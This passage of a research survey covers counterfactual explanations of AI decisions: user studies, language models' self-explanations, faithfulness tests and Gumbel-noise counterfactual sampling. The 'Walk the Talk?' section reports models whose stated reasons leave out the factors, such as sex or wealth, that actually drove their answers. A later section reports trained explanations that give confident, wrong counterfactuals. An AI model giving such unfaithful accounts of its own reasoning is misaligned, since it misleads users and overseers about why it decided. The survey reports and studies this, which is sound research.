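| Average semesters, timetable suited the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, timetable did not suit it | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

The two explanations led to acceptance about equally often. But when the timetable didn't suit the counterfactual, about nine in ten successful plans based on it included the extra semester, compared with just under half of those based on reason codes. Most people copied the counterfactual closely, even though they knew about the rent and earned a larger bonus for a faster plan. People given the ranked list of reason codes had to work out their own plan, and they paid more attention to time. One participant said the list felt more like advice and left more of a choice.

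Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetable to produce this problem, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does. The result supports the concern that Barocas and colleagues raised about lenders who can't see the rest of an applicant's life. It also favours American adverse-action notices, which list reasons in much the same way. However, the task made reason codes easier to use because another star never made things worse, whereas a real notice needn't tell the applicant which direction of change would help.

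Two follow-up experiments tested possible improvements. Bars showing how much each skill mattered didn't raise the acceptance rate significantly, and they led to slightly slower plans than the ranked list when the timetable was awkward. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one got more students accepted than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was awkward. In all three experiments, participants liked reason codes least.

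### Noticing when the model is wrong

In their last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne reversed every verdict. The alcohol app now judged people who had drunk too much to be under the limit, and its explanations were reversed to match, stating that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk less. These explanations correctly described how the faulty app worked, even though they were false about alcohol.

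People using the alcohol app found the explanations less helpful than people using the chemical app, and they agreed with the app's wrong verdicts less often (42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53%). They evidently relied on what they already knew about drinking. Counterfactual and causal explanations produced the same pattern. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked participants to report errors, and an app that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong. Still, it suggests that people can spot a fault from a what-if only if they know how the inputs should affect the decision. An applicant would recognise that her star sign is a bad reason for a refusal, but she might not notice that her savings were given the wrong weight.

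Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a system's recommendations. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of an app that advised on insulin doses. People who were shown contrastive rules felt they understood the app better, but the rules didn't help them predict its advice, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

Byrne reports newer experiments on persuasion using a well-known puzzle about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When an AI system recommended the opposite of what people had chosen, only a fifth to a quarter of them switched. When the system added that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse under their choice, between a third and nearly half switched.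 A matching causal statement, that previous outcomes had been good because of the recommended choice, didn't seem to have this effect.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so by that measure the people who switched chose neither better nor worse. The what-if also described the results of a decision, rather than a change in input that would have changed the system's output. But the experiments show that counterfactuals can be persuasive in themselves, which helps people only if the recommendation is good.

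Research on AI explanations of all kinds, not only counterfactuals, is divided on whether they protect people from errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which concerns radiology reports, people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of an AI prediction that was also wrong. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes appeared to do more harm than good. It would be rash to assume from this research that counterfactuals do or do not protect people from errors.

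### What people like, and whether control helps

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure because researchers only have to ask people about it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had about 200 people rate counterfactual explanations on seven qualities, including fairness, completeness and complexity. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether the rater thought someone could make the change, and trust, meaning whether the rater believed the change would work. People also tended to see an explanation as good or bad as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether feasibility produces satisfaction or whether people rate an explanation they like highly on every quality.

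Preferences also depend on who is asking. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual ones. That seems natural, since a patient wants to know what could have turned out differently, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether they understood the diagnosis any better.

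If people differ in what they want, it might help to let them adjust the explanations. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this in a laboratory with 64 people who were not AI experts. Everyone could ask for new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. For one group, the search settings stayed the same. For another, the computer varied them at random. The third group could exclude features and choose how heavily to weight the others, much as the refused applicant might tell a program to keep her income fixed.

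The three groups didn't differ measurably in how well they understood the model or in how satisfied they were. The people with control reported the most mental effort and frustration, and the people with fixed settings were the most likely to believe that they understood the model. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from control, so it is stronger evidence that control is tiring than that it has no benefit.

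Some other studies seem to contradict this result. Kölmel and colleagues cite one in which people who explored several counterfactuals for a loan decision understood more and were more satisfied than people who saw one, and another in which counterfactuals did better with interactive feedback than without it. They argue that such comparisons often give the interactive group more information as well as more control, and they designed their own experiment to keep the information equal. The extra information would explain much of the conflict, and this explanation fits Upadhyay and colleagues' finding that two counterfactuals got more students accepted. People seem to benefit from seeing more of the decision boundary, whether or not they choose which parts to see.

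### Which facts people change in imagination

Psychologists had reason to expect more from counterfactuals. When people hear "if there had been roses in the shop, there would have been lilies", they imagine the shop with both flowers and infer that it had neither. Byrne describes eye-tracking experiments in which listeners looked back and forth between pictures of these two possibilities. People who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" looked mainly at one picture. Holding two possibilities in mind lets people draw more inferences but takes effort. In one study that Warren and colleagues describe, people were slower and less accurate when asked whether a changed input would alter a system's recommendation than when asked to predict the recommendation from scratch.

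People are also selective about what they change, and they tend to choose the same things. They favour things within someone's control. According to Byrne, they also turn exceptional events into normal ones and change actions more than failures to act. They tend to change the first event in a chain of causes but the latest in a series of unrelated events. Warren and colleagues add that people rarely alter quantities such as time or speed when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided.

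When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they sometimes leave unchanged a factor that they consider a cause. In one experiment's scenario, a drunk driver hits a man who is driving home by an unusual route. Participants said that the drunk driver caused the crash, but when they imagined it not happening, they mostly changed the route. In another scenario, a woman picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder multiplication problem, and has 30 seconds to solve it in her head for a prize. When asked to complete "it wouldn't have happened if...", people mostly said that she should have picked the other envelope. When asked to complete "it happened because...", they mentioned the time limit, the lack of pen and paper, or her poor arithmetic as often as her choice.

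The envelope example also shows that when people imagine a change, they imagine its effects too. If she had picked the other envelope, she would have had an easier sum. A search that held every other input fixed would change the envelope and keep the difficult sum inside it.

Suppose the refused applicant had savings of 10 until last month, when she spent 6 on a car. The purchase was recent, unusual for her, and her own decision, so she will probably think, "If only I hadn't bought the car." The lender's form lists her savings of 4 but not the car. If the search scales each change by how much that feature varies among applicants, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, it will return an income of 52, which she may never have considered.

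Some methods come closer to how people think. Ustun and colleagues introduced lists of permitted actions, which reflect the preference for controllable changes. Methods that favour typical data roughly turn the exceptional into the normal, although what is typical of a lender's customers may not be normal for this applicant. In *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane built explanations from categories because people find them easier to understand. In *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, Domnich (2025) proposed a search that prefers each feature to move in the direction people would expect. An income of 35 with savings of 12.5 would also give the applicant a score of 50, but advice to earn less would baffle her, and this search would tend to avoid it.

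Explanations that more closely match how people imagine alternatives aren't always better. An explanation that includes only changes the applicant can easily picture could leave out a lender's bonus for a good address. People in the crash experiment made a similar omission when they imagined a different route but didn't change anything about the drunk driver.

### How many methods have been tested on people?

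In 2021, Mark Keane and three colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and criticised the field for designing methods by intuition. Researchers called their counterfactuals "good" for people because they were close, plausible or varied, but mostly hadn't tested this with users. Warren and colleagues report that only 21% of the reviewed papers included any user test, and about 7% tested the property that the new method was supposed to improve.

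The number of methods has since grown faster than the evidence. Warren and colleagues counted over 100 in 2022, and Upadhyay and colleagues counted more than 350 in 2025. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) still described the proposals as "for the most part untested". Upadhyay and colleagues described their study as the first user study of whether counterfactuals are the best format for people who want to reverse a decision.

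Later controlled experiments have therefore answered part of the criticism by comparing counterfactuals with causal explanations, reason codes and no explanation. They have done much less to show which method of computing counterfactuals is best for people. Warren and colleagues generated counterfactuals by changing one feature step by step until the verdict changed. Celar and Byrne described quantities only as "more" or "fewer", with no figures, so participants couldn't have benefited from a smaller change. Upadhyay and colleagues always used the nearest accepted résumé.

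These tasks also didn't require participants to work out what else would change. A course in one skill did not affect the student's other skills, and the alcohol explanations changed one input and kept the rest fixed, so participants were always right to assume that everything else would stay the same. The refused applicant would be wrong to assume this, because a raise would also increase her savings.

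## Can a language model say what would have changed its own answer?

A language model can answer a what-if query about itself in words, without a search. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which also refuses the applicant. She asks what would have changed the decision, and the model replies that savings of 10 would have been enough. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It takes little compute and reads well, but the model may have written it without working out how it would judge any other application.

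To test the explanation, someone gives the edited application to the same model in a new conversation. If the model now approves it, the explanation is valid.

The new conversation matters because the old one contains the refusal and the statement that savings of 10 would bring approval. In the old conversation, the model might approve the revised application only to match that statement, or refuse it again to match the refusal. Either result could differ from its decision on the same application from a new applicant, whose conversation would not include the earlier exchange.

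Text is also harder to edit in isolation than a number on a form, because changing one word usually changes what a reader infers about other things. If an edit to the applicant's covering letter makes her a surgeon instead of a nurse, a reader will also infer a higher income and a longer education. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its test with a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging. The edited review calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit changes the verdict from negative to positive, but it reverses three judgments at once, so it doesn't show which of them was needed.

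### Seven models on three complete datasets

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this difficulty by using lists of two to four features. The models judged whether a person earned over $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost over $1.5 million from its size, number of rooms and number of floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

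Each dataset contained every permitted combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in total. The researchers asked each model about every combination separately, which gave them its whole decision boundary. They could then look up whether a proposed edit would flip the model's answer, and find the smallest edit that would. The test compares each model only with itself, so it didn't matter whether the model was right about real incomes or house prices.

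The researchers measured distance by dividing each change by the feature's full range and averaging over the features. The "excess distance" is the distance to the proposed edit minus the distance to the nearest input that gets the other answer. Suppose that, for a 30-year-old, the nearest such input has one more level of education, on a scale of 24 levels. Its distance is (0 + 1/23) ÷ 2, or about 0.02. If the model proposes adding ten years of age, out of a range of 79, and three levels of education, the distance is (10/79 + 3/23) ÷ 2, or about 0.13, so the excess is about 0.11.

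The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table gives averages across them.

| Dataset | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When asked only for an edit that would flip their answer, the models nearly always found one but made larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three datasets. When it had to edit a house's details to move its answer above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the data in 46% of cases.

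When the prompt asked for the smallest edit and explained how to measure it, most edits no longer flipped the answer. Even o3's edits were valid only 50%, 40% and 32% of the time. The low excess figures in the last column overstate the models' performance because they cover only valid edits, and a small edit is valid only if the original was already close to the boundary. On average, the models found the exact smallest edit in 15% of cases.

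At the invented lender, an answer that overshoots would be "with an income of 200, savings of 100 and no debt, you would have been approved", which is true but useless. An answer that changes too little would be "with savings of 6, you would have been approved", which is false because savings of 6 give a score of 42. The second answer is worse for the applicant because she might act on it.

Mayne and colleagues checked three possible causes, including an unstable decision boundary and poor arithmetic. An unstable boundary was not the main problem. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B's answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91% of its failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. Poor arithmetic did not explain all the failures either. When asked to pick the nearest of four houses, models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the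 time, but o3 was always right and still failed the main test.

The remaining possible cause was poor self-prediction. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that they compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as some other model's, with no reasoning about what DeepSeek-R1 itself would answer. Prompting it to imagine receiving each candidate afresh raised validity on the house data only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its answers in a separate conversation. This is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from one model.

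A developer who can run the model could still use the overshooting edits as starting points for a search that shrinks the change, as CFNOW does. The resulting explanation would be based on runs of the model rather than on the model's own account of what would change its answer.

### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on their test, but Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong relationship between performance and model size. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.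 On the film reviews, the share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because most of the gain came among the smaller models. With the basic prompt, Llama's flip rate on reviews rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, then only to 82% at 70 billion. The open models in the 2025 test all had at least 27 billion parameters, so they were above the size range where the flip rate rose sharply.

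The measures differ too. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits and checked how much of the original text survived, but nobody can list every possible film review, so they couldn't know the smallest edit that would change the model's answer. A model could pass by reversing every opinion in a short review. Their flip rates for large models therefore resemble the 2025 results for unconstrained edits, which also had high validity. Neither paper gives reason to think that larger models can locate their decision boundary precisely.

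Success on the reviews may not require self-knowledge either. In the basic prompt, the paragraph "was classified as" negative, and the model had to make an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts. Nothing in the prompt identified the model as that classifier. Anyone who knows how positive reviews are worded could do this task for almost any competent classifier.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its answer before changing them. This usually produced smaller edits, and more of the edits fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But the explanations weren't reliably more faithful. Averaged over all the models and both tasks, 63% of the edits flipped the answer, compared with 62% under the basic prompt. For the three largest Qwen models, the flip rate fell on both tasks. Keeping the original answer in view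 while the model wrote its edit gave a slightly higher average of 65%.

### Does an explanation help others predict the model?

A model can be wrong about exactly which changes would alter its answer and still correctly describe what it relies on. Researchers test such descriptions by checking whether someone who has read the model's explanation can predict its answers to changed inputs, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, then guesses the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

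Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The changed questions were mostly real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient of another age with different cholesterol. Five other language models did the predicting. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

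(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. The gains varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Among the small open models, larger ones scored higher, but this trend disappeared among the large commercial models.

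Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations can therefore be useful on average but badly wrong in a particular case, such as one applicant's refusal.

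People gain less from a model's explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose far more than accuracy, though some of the increase may have come from considering the same question twice. One participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous.

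The result also depends on how the question changes. Human accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question added background facts, but fell by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 wrote. Language models acting as predictors gained more, about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. They agreed with the human guesses only about 60% of the time, so studies that use models as predictors may overstate what people learn. Researchers also differ in what they keep constant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps the background text and replaces only the question, which tests something different from altering a patient's record.

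### Do the stated reasons match the measured ones?

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the factors that models cite in their explanations with the factors that change their answers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex.

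Their method does this for each concept in a question. A second language model edits the question so that one concept changes or disappears, and the model under study answers each version 50 times. The concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old answers: for each answer, take its new share times the logarithm of the new share over the old, then add these up. In the nurse example, the share choosing the 54-year-old rose from 26% to 70%, so the raw effect of sex is

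0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

An effect of 0 means the answers stayed the same. Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

In one example, a rich man checked the oven temperature and a low-income man asked for help with measurements at a bake sale, and the question was who was generally incompetent.

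| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always responded that the answer could not be determined, and gave the ambiguous behaviour as the reason. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both often picked the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues think safety training led the models to avoid judging people by social group. That caution may be welcome, but the models' explanations did not mention it.

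The same gap appeared in medical exam questions. On a question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer, but almost always cited her vital signs, which had little. Faithfulness across the medical questions was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 30 questions and the margins of error were wide.

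The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes mishandles correlated concepts. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing just one may not change the model's answer, just as deleting one of two missed payments left a credit score unchanged. An explanation that cites both symptoms would then look unfaithful even though the model used both. The GPT-5.2 dilemma is easier to interpret because the researchers only had to swap the sexes.

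### Keeping the randomness fixed

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which is why GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of trials rather than all of them. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and a sampler then draws one. If the answer changes after an edit, the cause may be the edit or a different random draw. Running each version many times shows how the edit shifts the probabilities, but not what would have happened in the one run that produced the applicant's refusal.

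In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the randomness in sampling as a background condition and hold it fixed. Their sampler draws a noise number for every candidate token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, the sampler selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

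Suppose the lender's language model gives refusal a probability of 0.6 and approval 0.4, and the noise is 0.20 for refusal and 0.40 for approval.

| Application | Refusal, approval | Total for refusal | Total for approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.40 = −0.52 | refusal |
| More debt | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.40 = −0.80 | refusal |
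| More savings | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.40 = −0.29 | approval |

If she had more debt, a fresh run would still approve her 30% of the time by chance. When the noise is held fixed, an edit that makes refusal more likely relative to approval cannot turn a refusal into an approval, a property Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

If nobody recorded the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proposes inferring which values could have produced the observed text, which is the first of Pearl's three steps. Of all the noise values that lead to refusal when its probability is 0.6, five in six (0.5 ÷ 0.6) still do so when it is 0.5. The applicant with more savings would therefore have had a one-in-six chance of approval in that run, although half of new applicants with the same figures would be approved. *Abstract Counterfactuals for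 Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always favours the token that actually appeared, as it does here with the refusal. That may be unwelcome if the edit changes what the token means.

For longer texts, the sampler must reuse the original noise at each position. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the continuation begins partway through the text and would get the noise meant for the opening. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every token. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When "blue" is replaced with "purple", the model adds that it is the colour of lavender if the noise is reused, but writes an unrelated sentence if new noise is drawn.

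Keeping the sampling noise fixed doesn't guarantee a similar text. In a story by Llama 3 8B, renaming Captain Lyra as Captain Maeve left the opening unchanged, but the name alone shifted the later probabilities enough to change the ending from a lonely captain to a reunion with a lost love.

They also had the model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. In one version, they kept the details between sex and income, such as occupation, and regenerated only what followed them. In the other, they let those details change as well. After the change of sex, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The results varied more when the other details could change. The invented men and women originally had the same median income, so comparing medians would have missed this pattern.

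As with causal equations, different samplers can fit the same output but give different counterfactuals. However, a developer can choose the sampler in advance, unlike the causes of an applicant's savings. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to rewrite student work for a different target score while keeping it close to the original.

### Newer models, and training for self-prediction

The evidence on minimal edits comes from older models than the evidence on simulatability. The 2025 test covered models released up to April of that year, and Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used models from 2024. Newer models might do better, but neither study tested them. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models on questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 did best, with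 65 out of 100. These questions test reasoning about the world, though, and a model could be good at that and still be unable to predict its own answers.

Researchers have also tried to train the ability directly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model looks for odd behaviour in another and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short program for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers filtered out edits that changed several things at once for their evaluation.

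They then used the results to train two Qwen models to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts, did about as well as the trained models. These questions test only the forward form of the what-if query, so the model doesn't have to find an edit, let alone the smallest one.

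Researchers disagree about whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues found that a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well. But in the 2026 simulatability study, Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B learned to describe its own internal features from far less data than another model needed.

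Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a subtler sign of self-knowledge in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. They took the correct answers for this training from the model's original behaviour, which shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old. The training also penalised changes in behaviour; without that penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

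An applicant would need more than a yes or no about an edit she had thought of herself, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to explain their behaviour in their own words. Only the larger model became better at recognising when a hint had swayed its answer. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.
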